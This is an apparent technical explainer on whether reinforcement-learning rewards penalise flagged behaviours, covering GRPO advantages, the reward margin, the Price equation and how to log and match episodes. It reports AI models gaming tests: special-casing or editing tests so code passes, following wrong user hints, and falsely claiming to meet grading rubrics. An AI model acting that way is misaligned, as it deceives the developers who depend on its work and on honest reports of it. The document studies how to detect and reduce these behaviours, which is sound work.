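# Checking whether reward penalises flagged episodes during reinforcement learning

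## How reinforcement learning turns scores into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a scorer rates each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers use this stage of training after the model has learned to predict text, both to teach skills such as programming and to discourage unwanted habits. Some of these habits survive, possibly because the scores never penalised them. To check, developers collect training attempts that show the unwanted behaviour and attempts at the same tasks that do not, then compare their scores. If the two groups scored equally well, the scores did not steer the model away from the behaviour.

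The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a safety document Anthropic released with the model in early 2025, reports that the model occasionally special-cased tests when using coding tools that let it edit files and run tests on its own. It wrote code that returned the values the tests expected instead of solving the general problem. Sometimes it edited the tests to match its output. This usually happened after several attempts at a general solution had failed, and the model often left a code comment marking the special case. User testing missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic attributed it to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and added partial mitigations before launch.

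*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that coding agents still hard-code answers to the tests that check their work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it evaluated exploits flawed task specifications. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It also said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

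A developer may try to train special-casing out of a coding model and still find it in the code the model writes. To work out why, the developer needs to know something about what happens in a single training step.

### Sampling and scoring

The steps here follow Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which DeepSeek-R1 and other systems have since used. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the same sequence: draw a batch of tasks, sample several outputs for each, score them, convert the scores into advantages, and update the model.

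An episode is one complete attempt by the model at one task. Papers also call it a rollout, a completion or a trajectory. It may be a page of reasoning and an answer to a mathematics question, or dozens of edits and test runs on an agentic coding task. The episodes the model produces for the same task in the same training step form a group. Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 episodes per question, while *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight.

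Each episode then receives a numerical reward, which can come from two kinds of scorer. A reward model is a learned model that scores responses. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people or AI systems pick the better of two responses to the same question, and it learns to reproduce those choices. A grader is any other scorer, such as a test suite that returns 1 when all tests pass, a program that compares a final answer with the known one, or a language model that applies a written rubric. Training runs often combine scorers. In *SCOPE-RL*, for instance, a rule decides whether the answer is correct. In the second stage of training, a language model also labels the individual reasoning steps of correct episodes as useful, redundant, mistaken and so on, and these labels determine how much reward each correct episode earns.

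### Flags

A flag marks an episode that shows the undesired behaviour. A person, a rule or a classifier can apply it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a usable definition for special-casing. Its monitor flags a solution that copies specific values from the visible tests into the code, or that returns hard-coded values which pass the visible tests but would not generalise. Passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough for a flag, because the solution may be a sincere attempt with a bug.

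A clean episode is one that a person or a monitor checked and did not flag. An unchecked episode is neither flagged nor clean, and the comparison should not count it as either. A clean episode may still contain bad behaviour that the check missed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) assumes a weak monitor that detects some instances of the bad behaviour and never flags others.

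Flagging an episode is separate from rewarding it. A classifier may flag an episode for special-casing while the test suite gives it full marks because the tests passed. The flag affects training only if the developers include it in the reward calculation. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet case, the classifiers were part of Anthropic's safety monitoring, so the fact that they detected special-casing does not show how it affected the reward.

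### From rewards to advantages

The update does not act on the raw reward. It acts on the advantage, which measures how much better an episode scored than some baseline. In GRPO the baseline is the group's own average:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the episode's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all episodes in its group. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second trained network, the value function, rather than from the group. The value function predicts the score to expect from a given point in the text.

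A made-up group of eight episodes on one coding task shows how the formula works. Two episodes solve the task properly and two special-case the tests, and all four pass. The other four fail without special-casing. With the tests alone, a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. In this example, the developers then add a penalty of 0.5 for each special-cased episode.

| Episodes | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward, with penalty | Advantage |
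|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 proper solutions | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.51 |
| 2 special-cased passes | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| 4 ordinary failures | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 |

When the reward comes only from tests, special-casing gets exactly the same encouragement as a proper solution. The penalty reduces this encouragement, but the special-cased episodes still score above the group's average of 0.375, so their advantage is positive and the update makes them more likely. In this group, the deduction would have to exceed two thirds of a point for their advantage to become negative. A developer who looked only at the reward code would see a penalty for special-casing and might reasonably conclude that training was discouraging it.

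An advantage therefore depends on the rest of the group. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that the advantages within a group always sum to zero, so one episode can have a positive advantage only if others have negative ones. If seven episodes fail on a harder task and a single special-cased one passes, that episode's advantage under the plain test suite is about +2.65, far more than in the mixed group above. This is worrying because hard tasks are where we would expect special-casing, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to resort to it when it could not find a general solution.

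If every episode in a group gets the same reward, the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. Liu and colleagues note that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero. The group's rewards then contribute nothing to training, whether all eight episodes solved the task, all eight failed or all eight cheated successfully. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a run in which every episode of every group scored zero for 156 steps and the model learned nothing from them.

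Dividing by the standard deviation also puts every group on a common scale. If the rewards in a group differ only because flagged episodes score 0.1 lower, the advantages are the same as if those episodes scored a full point lower. A raw reward gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of rewards in its group.

### From advantages to a changed model

In the last part of the step, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the text in episodes with a positive advantage more likely and the text in episodes with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

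When the reward arrives only at the end of an episode, as is usual, every token (word fragment) the model writes in that episode gets the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues treat this as GRPO's main weakness because the method can credit one episode over another but not one part of an episode over another part. In a special-cased episode that passes, the sensible reading of the task, the tidy variable names and the hard-coded return value all get the same advantage. A negative advantage likewise lowers the probability of everything in the episode, including whatever was good in it. Some systems score each reasoning step separately, so the advantage can vary along the episode. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that does this.

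GRPO restrains the update in two ways, both taken from earlier practice with PPO. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set band around its old value within one step. The objective also includes a penalty for drift from a reference copy of the model, with a weight that developers choose. Both make training more stable, but they also limit how fast any behaviour can disappear, even one that clearly lowers the reward.

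Then the updated model samples new episodes, and the cycle repeats.

### Where the removal of a behaviour can fail

Followed from beginning to end, the process offers four points at which an attempt to remove special-casing can go wrong.

1. The behaviour never appears in training. The algorithm shifts probability among outputs that the model actually produces, and as Soubki and colleagues point out, a trait that no output displays can neither rise nor fall. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model rarely gets stuck, it may never special-case a test there, and will arrive in deployment with the habit intact.

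2. The reward does not count against it. The scorer may be blind to the behaviour, like a test suite that checks only return values, or it may actively favour it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) has the classic illustration: a program learning a boat-racing game scored more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets than it could by finishing the course. A recent one involves a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. As Rogero recounts, it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable outputs that did not, and the models trained on it duly began to mention them.

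3. The update is too weak. The reward may point in the right direction while flagged episodes are too few, the differences too small beside everything else that moves the score, or the run too short. Clipping and the penalty on drift add to this.

4. The change does not carry over to deployment. The model may stop special-casing on the training tasks and continue elsewhere. Rogero cites work by Anthropic in which training on human feedback drove misbehaviour out of casual chats and left it in place on more complex tasks.

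Comparing the scores of flagged and clean episodes checks for a failure in the reward (point 2). The comparison requires flagged episodes, so it is impossible if the behaviour never appeared in training. Even if flagged episodes score lower, the update may have been too weak, or the change may not have reached deployment.

### The reward margin and its sign

The quantity to compute is the reward margin:

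reward margin = mean reward of clean episodes − mean reward of flagged episodes, on the same tasks

A positive margin means that the reward penalises the behaviour, and a negative margin means that it favours the behaviour. Scoring is neutral when the margin is zero, meaning that flagged and clean episodes on the same task receive the same reward on average. The order of subtraction is a convention, but reports should state it, because a reader who assumes the opposite order will mistake a bonus for a penalty.

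In the group of eight above, the six clean episodes (two proper solutions and four failures) average 0.33 under the plain test suite, and the two flagged ones average 1. The reward margin is −0.67, so the reward favours special-casing. With the deduction of 0.5, the margin shrinks to −0.17 but is still negative, which matches the positive advantage that the special-cased episodes kept in the table. GRPO subtracts the same mean from every episode in a group and divides by the same standard deviation, so within one group the gap in average advantage between clean and flagged episodes equals the reward margin divided by that standard deviation. The gap and the margin therefore always have the same sign. Other things equal, a positive margin will push down the behaviour rate (the share of the model's episodes that show the behaviour).

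## What it means for reward to penalise a behaviour

Suppose the flagged episodes on a coding task average 0.6 and the clean episodes on the same task average 0.8. The reward margin is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so the reward penalises the behaviour even though the flagged episodes earned positive scores. If the flagged episodes on another task average −1 and the clean ones average −2, the margin is −2 − (−1) = −1, so the reward favours the behaviour despite the negative scores.

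The raw score misleads because the update acts on advantages. Adding ten points to every reward in a group also raises the group mean by ten, so the advantages don't change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, introduces the baseline as a value that reduces the variance of policy updates, but dropping it would not make the raw score more meaningful. Without a baseline, if all the rewards were positive, the update would push up the probability of every sampled episode. But the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to one, so on average the outputs with the smallest push would lose probability to the rest.

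A reward penalises a behaviour, for a given model on given tasks, when flagged episodes score lower on average than clean episodes on the same tasks. Within a group, the mean reward lies between the flagged mean and the clean mean, so flagged episodes have a negative average advantage exactly when their mean is the lower of the two.

The definition says "for a given model on given tasks" because whether reward penalises a behaviour depends on both. In the previous section's coding example, with its half-point deduction, every special-cased pass earns 0.5 and the clean episodes average the share of them that solve the task, so the margin is that share minus 0.5. With two of six clean episodes succeeding, the margin was −0.17. If the model improves until four of the six succeed, the margin becomes +0.17, and the same reward code now penalises special-casing instead of favouring it. On a mixed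 set of tasks, reward can favour special-casing on the hard tasks and penalise it on the easy ones in the same training step.

### The Price equation

The sign of the margin gives the direction in which a behaviour will move, but predicting how far it will move requires an equation that relates changes in the model's probabilities to changes in the behaviour rate. Soubki and colleagues derived one in November 2026 and recognised it as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. Here the population is the set of the model's possible outputs.

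The equation needs two quantities for each pair of a prompt x and an output a:

- s(x, a) is the trait score, the amount of the trait that the output shows. With a yes-or-no flag, s is 1 for a flagged episode and 0 for a clean one.
- ω(x, a) is the probability of the pair after the update divided by its probability before. An ω of 1.1 means that the update made the output 10% more likely.

The trait level T is the average of s over everything the model is likely to produce. For a yes-or-no flag, T is the behaviour rate.

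The derivation uses E for an average over the old model's outputs and s′ for the trait score after the update, in case the score itself has changed.

1. Averaging over the new model's outputs is the same as averaging over the old model's outputs with weights ω. The new trait level is therefore E[ω s′], and the change is ΔT = E[ω s′] − E[s].
2. Write s′ as s + Δs. Then ΔT = E[ω s] − E[s] + E[ω Δs].
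3. The new probabilities must sum to one, so E[ω] = 1, and E[s] can be written as E[ω] E[s].
4. E[ω s] − E[ω] E[s] is the definition of a covariance, which gives

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the update raised the probability of outputs that show the trait more than the probability of other outputs. The remaining term, the transmission term, covers changes in a given output's trait score.

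The transmission term is zero for any trait visible in the output. A function that returns a hard-coded value does so whichever version of the model wrote it, so Δs = 0, and the behaviour rate can change only because the model writes such functions more or less often. The derivation assumes that the old model could have produced any output the new one can, which holds for language models that sample from their full distribution.

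The transmission term returns in two situations. The first is a change of monitor. If a developer retrains the special-casing classifier halfway through a run, it may flag code that it previously did not, which changes the recorded behaviour rate independently of the reward. The second is when the trait is something inside the network, such as the activity of a feature that a probe reads from the model's internal state. An update can change how the network represents a concept, so the same text may produce a different reading afterwards.

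Soubki and colleagues studied internal features while keeping their measurement fixed for any given text. They trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems for 20 updates, measured features at layer 12, and let training change only the layers above it. They followed 15 features, of which five initially correlated positively with correct answers, five correlated negatively, and five had almost no correlation. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, mostly within three to five updates, while the uncorrelated ones ended up roughly where they had started. The selection term alone predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that the calculation also works for internal traits, though few developers would freeze half of a production model in order to use it.

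### From the Price equation to the reward margin

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any update by any algorithm. It cannot forecast anything by itself, because ω compares the model before the update with the model after it. Soubki and colleagues estimate ω by computing the probability of sampled outputs under both versions, and they describe the result as an accounting mechanism. A developer who has only rewards and flags must assume something about how rewards change probabilities.

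The simplest assumption is that the update multiplies each episode's probability by about 1 + ηA, where A is the episode's advantage and η is a small number that sets the step size. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the closely related exponential form and similarly finds that the average level of a feature changes by about η times its covariance with the reward.

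For a yes-or-no flag the covariance has a simple form. Let p be the behaviour rate on one task. The advantages in a group average zero, so ω = 1 + ηA averages one, as it must, and Cov(ω, s) = η Cov(A, s). The covariance between any quantity and a 0-or-1 label equals p(1 − p) times the difference between its average in the labelled cases and its average in the rest. For advantages, that difference (flagged minus clean) is the reward margin with its sign reversed, divided by the group's standard deviation. Putting these together:

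change in p ≈ −η × p(1 − p) × reward margin / group standard deviation

Besides η, the size of the change depends on how common the behaviour already is, how large the margin is, and how much the rewards in the group vary. For a whole batch, the change is the average of the expression over tasks. Wang and colleagues likewise average covariances computed for each prompt, because the update reweights each prompt's outputs separately. This is also the reason to match episodes by task before comparing them.

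### A group of eight

Take a made-up group of eight episodes on one task, three flagged and five clean. The flagged episodes scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the clean ones 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. The group mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15. With η = 0.1:

| Episode | Reward | Advantage | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.9 | +1.67 | 1.167 |
| Flagged | 0.8 | +1.00 | 1.100 |
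| Flagged | 0.7 | +0.33 | 1.033 |
| Clean | 0.7 | +0.33 | 1.033 |
| Clean | 0.6 | −0.33 | 0.967 |
| Clean | 0.6 | −0.33 | 0.967 |
| Clean | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.900 |
| Clean | 0.4 | −1.67 | 0.833 |

The clean mean is 0.56 and the flagged mean is 0.80, so the reward margin is −0.24. The behaviour rate p is 3/8, so p(1 − p) is about 0.234. The formula gives a change of −0.1 × 0.234 × (−0.24 / 0.15) = +0.0375, so one update raises the rate from 37.5% to about 41%. Adding up the last column gives the same answer, since the total probability of the three flagged episodes rises from 3/8 to 3.3/8.

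The best clean episode gained exactly as much as the worst flagged one. The formula describes only the average flagged episode and the average clean episode, not any single pair.

A deduction for flagged episodes would have to exceed 0.24 to reverse the direction. If the developers took 0.3 off each flagged score, the margin would be +0.06, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.10, and the rate would fall to roughly 36%.

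The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the episodes show the behaviour and small when almost none or almost all do. At a rate of 1%, the original margin and spread would add only about 0.16 percentage points per update, which is easy to miss in a noisy plot. This is still a faster relative increase than in the example, and it compounds. The odds of the behaviour would grow by about a sixth with every update, and if the margin and spread stayed the same, the rate would pass 50% after roughly 30 updates on that task. In practice the margin and spread would change, because the rest of the group changes as the model learns. Even so, a low behaviour rate early in a run is not evidence that the reward is keeping the behaviour down.

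### What the formula leaves out

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the step gets larger. It also assumes that the eight sampled episodes are representative of the model's behaviour on the task. Three flags out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 75%, so a single group is too small to give a reliable estimate of the behaviour rate.

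Real updates do not multiply every probability by exactly 1 + ηA. Clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model both alter the update. Even without them, gradient steps treat common and rare outputs differently. In the simplest model, a table with one adjustable number for each possible answer, the expected change in an answer's number is proportional to its advantage multiplied by its current probability. A rare answer with a large advantage can therefore gain less than the formula implies, because the model seldom samples it.

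The formula's most serious omission is that it treats each task as if the model had separate parameters for it, when a language model uses the same parameters for every task. An update that makes special-casing more likely on a database task may also make it more likely on a sorting task, even if the reward penalises it there. The behaviour rate on the sorting task can then rise even though the margin on that task is positive and correctly measured.

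### Traits that grow without a reward

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training amplifies or suppresses it even though the reward does not target it. They compare this to Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had piebald coats and floppy ears.

The experimenters began with a model small enough to calculate everything exactly, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Every action had a hidden quality, and higher quality made a reward of 1 more likely. Each action also had or lacked a trait. The trait had no direct effect on the reward, but the experimenters controlled how strongly it correlated with quality and how common it was initially. They trained for 2,000 GRPO updates with groups of eight, and repeated each setting with five random seeds.

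The trait spread when it tended to accompany quality and declined when it tended to accompany poor quality. The reward was identical in every setting, so only the correlation could account for the difference. The selection term reproduced each curve, as expected, because the Price equation has to hold exactly in a table this small. The experiment is useful mainly for showing how many samples an estimate needs. With at least 64 sampled outputs per update, the estimate of the total change ended within about half a percentage point of the true value, while smaller samples missed by as much as 2.4 points.

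The table has no shared parameters, so an update on one prompt doesn't change the others. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model that does share parameters across prompts, was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four options. Except in a control condition without hints, each prompt included a hint from the user, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Each condition had three seeds, and each run had 100 updates, each on 16 new questions with eight responses per question.

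Every trained model answered the same 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. A model's reliance on hints was measured as the rate at which it chose a particular wrong option when the hint named that option, minus the rate at which it chose the same option when the hint named another. A model that ignores hints scores 0 and one that always copies them scores 1.

The models trained with hints of at least 50% accuracy ended up following almost every wrong hint. Those trained with 10% or 25% accuracy, or with none, stayed near zero. Across the conditions, the Price estimate of the change was within 0.033 of the direct measurement.

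### Why the model learned to follow hints

The reward came from a program that checked only the answer, so agreeing with the user did not itself add to the reward. A reward model trained on human preferences, by contrast, can learn to score agreement highly. Computing the reward margin separately for right and wrong hints explains most of the result.

Suppose an episode is flagged if its answer matches the hint. When the hint is right, every flagged episode earns 1 and every clean one earns 0, so the margin is −1, the largest possible encouragement. When the hint is wrong, flagged episodes earn 0 and clean ones earn 1 if they are correct. A model that guesses at random would be correct in a third of its clean episodes, which gives a margin of +0.33. Random guessing is a fair first approximation for this model because its whole response was limited to 16 tokens, which left hardly any room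 to work out an answer.

Weighting the two margins by how often each kind of hint occurred gives a prediction for every condition:

| Hints correct in training | Average margin for a model that guesses | Following of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.20 | Near zero |
| 25% | 0 | Near zero |
| 50% | −0.33 | Almost every hint |
| 75% | −0.67 | Almost every hint |
| 90% | −0.87 | Almost every hint |

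The margins are a back-of-envelope calculation, and the last column gives what Soubki and colleagues observed. The calculated turning point is 25%, where a hint is worth as much as a guess. The observed change falls between 25% and 50%.

The model could not distinguish right hints from wrong ones without working out the sum, which it was bad at. Because the same parameters were used for all questions, updates on questions with right hints strengthened a general habit of copying, while updates on questions with wrong hints weakened it. The net change in copying depended on which effect was larger. A model that could already do the arithmetic would probably have learned something else. On questions with right hints, all of its answers would be correct and match the hint, so those groups would have no reward differences and teach it nothing about hints, while reward on questions with wrong hints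 would still penalise copying.

A developer running the check could easily miss this. Most people would define the undesired behaviour as agreeing with a user who is wrong, and a monitor using that definition flags episodes only when the hint is wrong. When the hint is wrong, the margin is positive in every condition, so the developer would correctly conclude that the reward penalises agreement with wrong hints. The model would still learn to agree with nearly all of them.

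The remedy is to compute the margin separately for each condition, including those where the same habit looks harmless. For hints, this means giving one margin for right hints and one for wrong hints, with the share of training questions in each. In the 25% row, a margin of −1 on a quarter of the questions and +0.33 on the others gives an average of zero, which looks like neutral scoring. If the developers later changed the mix of questions, the average would move away from zero even though the grader was the same.

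Choosing the conditions is difficult. The ones that matter are those that change the reward but not the model's behaviour. For special-casing, one candidate is whether the visible tests cover everything the task asks for. Where they do, code written closely to the tests may also be correct, and the reward will encourage the habit of writing to the tests without any monitor flagging it.

### Selection of motives

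Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies the argument to the cognitive patterns that produce outputs, such as motivations. Its behavioural selection model holds that training selects a pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its selection. The patterns an AI model already tends towards also affect which ones are selected. In the arithmetic experiment, copying the hint and doing the sum are two such patterns. They give the same answer whenever the hint is right, so on those questions they earn the same reward, and the pattern that is easier for a weak model to carry out has the advantage.

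Arguments of this kind are mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a quantitative version called Trait Selection Decomposition. This formal framework describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and Apollo Research reports having verified it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that make misaligned traits more common. A strongly negative reward margin would be an obvious candidate.

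### Comparing episodes or editing them

Another way to check whether a reward penalises a behaviour is to remove the behaviour from a response, leave every other character unchanged, and see how the score changes. Wang and colleagues call the resulting drop in score the feature's price. Because nothing else differs between the two versions, the price measures the effect of the feature itself, whereas the reward margin also includes the effects of everything that tends to come with it. The hint experiment shows how much the two can differ. Agreement with the hint has a price of exactly zero once we fix whether the answer is correct, yet agreement still spread.

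Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches as forecasts. They retrained eight versions of a reward model, raising or lowering the reward attached to four features of a response: headers and bold type, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. A ninth version, the placebo, kept the original rewards. After fixing their forecasts, they trained six starting models against each of the nine versions for 200 steps, which made 54 runs. One forecast used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, which is the counterpart of the reward margin for features with many values. The other used the change in the reward attached to each feature.

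Both forecasts got the direction right for all 20 changes where the forecast had the same sign for every starting model. They differed on size, with the covariance explaining 82% of the change after 200 steps and the measured effect of deleting features on reward explaining 50%. Most of the gap came from length, because responses with more formatting also tend to be longer, and a reward model that favours one may end up favouring the other. The effects of separate deletions also don't add up to the effect of deleting everything together. Deleting headers and bold type from a response lowered its reward by 0.17 standard deviations, deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.03, and deleting all of them lowered it by 0.49.

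These figures exclude two of the eight altered reward models. Response length grew uncontrollably under both, with 48% and 30% of responses hitting the length limit, so the researchers excluded them under a rule they had fixed in advance. The forecasts also concern the effect of changing a reward, whereas the usual check concerns a reward as it stands. The same first-order formula covers both uses, so the result is good but somewhat indirect evidence for comparing episodes.

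The experiments also showed that forecasts became less dependable over longer stretches of training. Early on, the response to a change in reward did not depend on the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the formula can leave that penalty out with little harm over a few dozen steps. Wang and colleagues used the covariance to rank their altered reward models by how much each would widen the gap between the score that training optimised and the score from stronger judges. The ranking was nearly perfect over the first 30 steps but had reversed by step 200, although the order held for three real upgrades of the reward model. When they recomputed the covariance at a later checkpoint, the incentive that followed a cut in reward had sometimes grown and sometimes changed sign. A margin from the start of a run can therefore have the wrong sign by the end, so a developer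 who wants to know why a behaviour survived needs flagged and clean episodes from several points in training.

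## Choosing flagged and clean episodes that can be compared

### What to log

A developer can compare only the episodes that the training run saved, so the preparation starts before training does. For each episode, the log needs the following:

| Field | Use in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Task | Pairs flagged episodes with clean ones on the same task |
| Group and training step | Identify episodes that had the same baseline and came from the same version of the model |
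| Full text, including tool calls | Lets someone flag the episode again with a better monitor |
| Every reward component | Shows which scorer favours the behaviour |
| Total reward | Gives the reward margin |
| Advantage | Gives the quantity that the update acted on |
| Flag, with its source and version | Separates a change in behaviour from a change of monitor |

The training code should log the advantage directly, because algorithms calculate it differently. For example, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

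The log should also keep whole groups. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) notes that one undeserved reward shifts the group's baseline and so changes the advantages of the other episodes. Suppose three honest episodes score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.5, so the update encourages the best one. If a fourth episode scores 1.0 by special-casing, the mean rises to 0.625 and the update discourages even the best honest episode. A log of only the suspicious episode would not show this and would contain nothing to compare it with. If storage is limited, it is better to save a random sample of complete groups.

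A developer who wants to use the Price equation must also save the model before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues measured traits on a fixed set of prompts outside the training groups. Using a fixed set is worthwhile even without the rest of the calculation, since the rate of a behaviour on training tasks can change just because the mix of tasks changed.

### How to flag

A keyword search takes the least effort and suits behaviours that consist of a word or a stock phrase, though most searches need a second pass to check the matches. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which the model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the grading rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the task asked for. The language model grading the answers could still give them high scores. Phrase matching picked out 3,082 of 4,096 responses from one checkpoint. Some of those claims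 might have been true, so the researchers had a language model regrade the matching responses with instructions not to reward the claim alone.

A trained classifier can pick up patterns that no word list covers and takes little compute per episode, but it needs labelled examples. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, warn that classifiers built in one context and applied in another are likely to make systematic errors. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so a classifier built on early episodes may make such errors by the end of the run.

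A language model can judge episodes against a written definition. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a typical prompt for monitoring a coding assistant, in versions with and without the assistant's private reasoning. The judge states the task, describes what the final answer does, notes anything concerning, weighs the evidence, and then gives a score from 1 (clean) to 10 (unambiguous misbehaviour). This prompt covers anything concerning, suspicious or bad, which is too broad for a reward check. A prompt for checking special-casing should define special-casing, or the flagged episodes will be a mixture of behaviours that may receive different rewards. The developer must also choose a cut-off. A reasonable choice is to count scores of 7 and above as flagged and scores of 1 or 2 as clean, and to have a person read the rest.

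Human reading is slow, but it provides the standard for judging the other methods. Readers should not see the reward. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied a similar problem in economics, where the aim was to estimate how much more remote jobs pay when a language model decides from each advertisement whether the job is remote. When a person labelled advertisements with the salary in view, the labels tracked pay about three times as steeply as when the same person read without it. Farahat calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive, but hiding the reward takes almost no effort. It does need some care, because removing every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the evidence of remote work in 6 to 12% of the advertisements. Similarly, a script that strips test results from a coding transcript could remove the evidence that the model edited the tests.

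### How to match

The most direct design compares flagged and clean episodes from the same group. These episodes are attempts at the same task by the same version of the model, and they share a baseline. The comparison uses the rewards from training, so it reflects what happened in the training run.

Comparing episodes within a group only works for groups that contain both flagged and clean episodes. If 2% of episodes show the behaviour and groups have eight episodes, about 15% of groups will contain at least one flagged episode, and fewer if the behaviour clusters on particular tasks. Developers who have too few of these groups can match episodes on the same task from neighbouring training steps. But the model changes between those steps, so part of any difference in reward may come from its general improvement.

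In the second design, which extends Wang and colleagues' deletions, the developer edits episodes to add or remove the behaviour and scores both versions. This works even when no group contains both flagged and clean episodes. A language model usually does the editing, and it tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* using film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that those beginning with a vowel no longer did, and vice versa. One review with typos scored −7.6 under a reward model, and its rewrite scored −5.6. The initial letter should have had no effect on the score, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked.

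They solve this by rewriting each text twice, restoring the original attribute the second time, and comparing the two rewrites. In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the measured effect of the initial vowel was zero, as it should be. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

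The first assumption may fail when a behaviour is easier to add than to remove. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a judge model rated direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. A method that based its edits on evidence greatly narrowed the gap, scoring 9.60 for additions and 9.32 for removals. Special-casing is even harder to remove. An editor can quickly replace a working function with hard-coded values, but to remove special-casing from a failed attempt it would have to solve the problem, and the edited episode would then differ from the original in much more than the behaviour.

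The third design is a regression that predicts reward from the flag, length, difficulty and other features. It uses all the data, which helps when flagged episodes are scattered over many tasks. If it includes a separate term for each task, it compares episodes only within tasks. Farahat, using an older result, gives each task's weight in this regression as its share of the data times p(1 − p), where p is the share of its episodes that are flagged. The factor p(1 − p) also governs how fast a behaviour rate can change, so the regression gives most weight to the tasks where the rate can change fastest.

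Regression can also adjust for too much. Special-casing gets its reward by passing the tests, so adjusting for whether the tests passed will remove the effect the regression is meant to find. The pass rate of clean episodes is a safer measure of task difficulty than the pass rate of the whole group, because special-cased passes raise the group's rate and can make the tasks on which the model cheats most look easy.

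The designs can lead to different conclusions about the same reward. Suppose a grader starts from 1 point, deducts 0.1 for every 100 tokens, and deducts 0.05 for an unsupported claim of success. Episodes with such a claim stop early and average 300 tokens, while clean ones average 500. The flagged mean is 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.65 and the clean mean is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The reward margin is −0.15, so training will make the claims more common. Deleting the claim from an episode raises its score by 0.05, and a regression that adjusts for length also finds a penalty of 0.05. Both results are correct, but a developer who relied on them would wrongly expect the claims to become less common.

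The developer should therefore compare logged rewards within groups to find out whether a run penalised a behaviour. Edits and regression can then help explain why the margin is positive or negative. In this example, they would identify the length deduction as the part to change.

### The pooling error

A developer who skips the matching and compares all flagged episodes with all clean ones can get the sign wrong. In this made-up example, the model resorts to special-casing mostly on hard tasks:

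| Tasks | Flagged episodes | Mean reward | Clean episodes | Mean reward | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Easy | 20 | 0.95 | 180 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Pooled | 100 | 0.51 | 200 | 0.82 | +0.31 |

Flagged episodes score 0.30 more than clean episodes on hard tasks and 0.05 more on easy tasks, so the reward favours special-casing on both. When the tasks are pooled, the flagged mean is (80 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.51 and the clean mean is (20 × 0.10 + 180 × 0.90) / 200 = 0.82, which makes flagged episodes appear to be penalised by 0.31 points.

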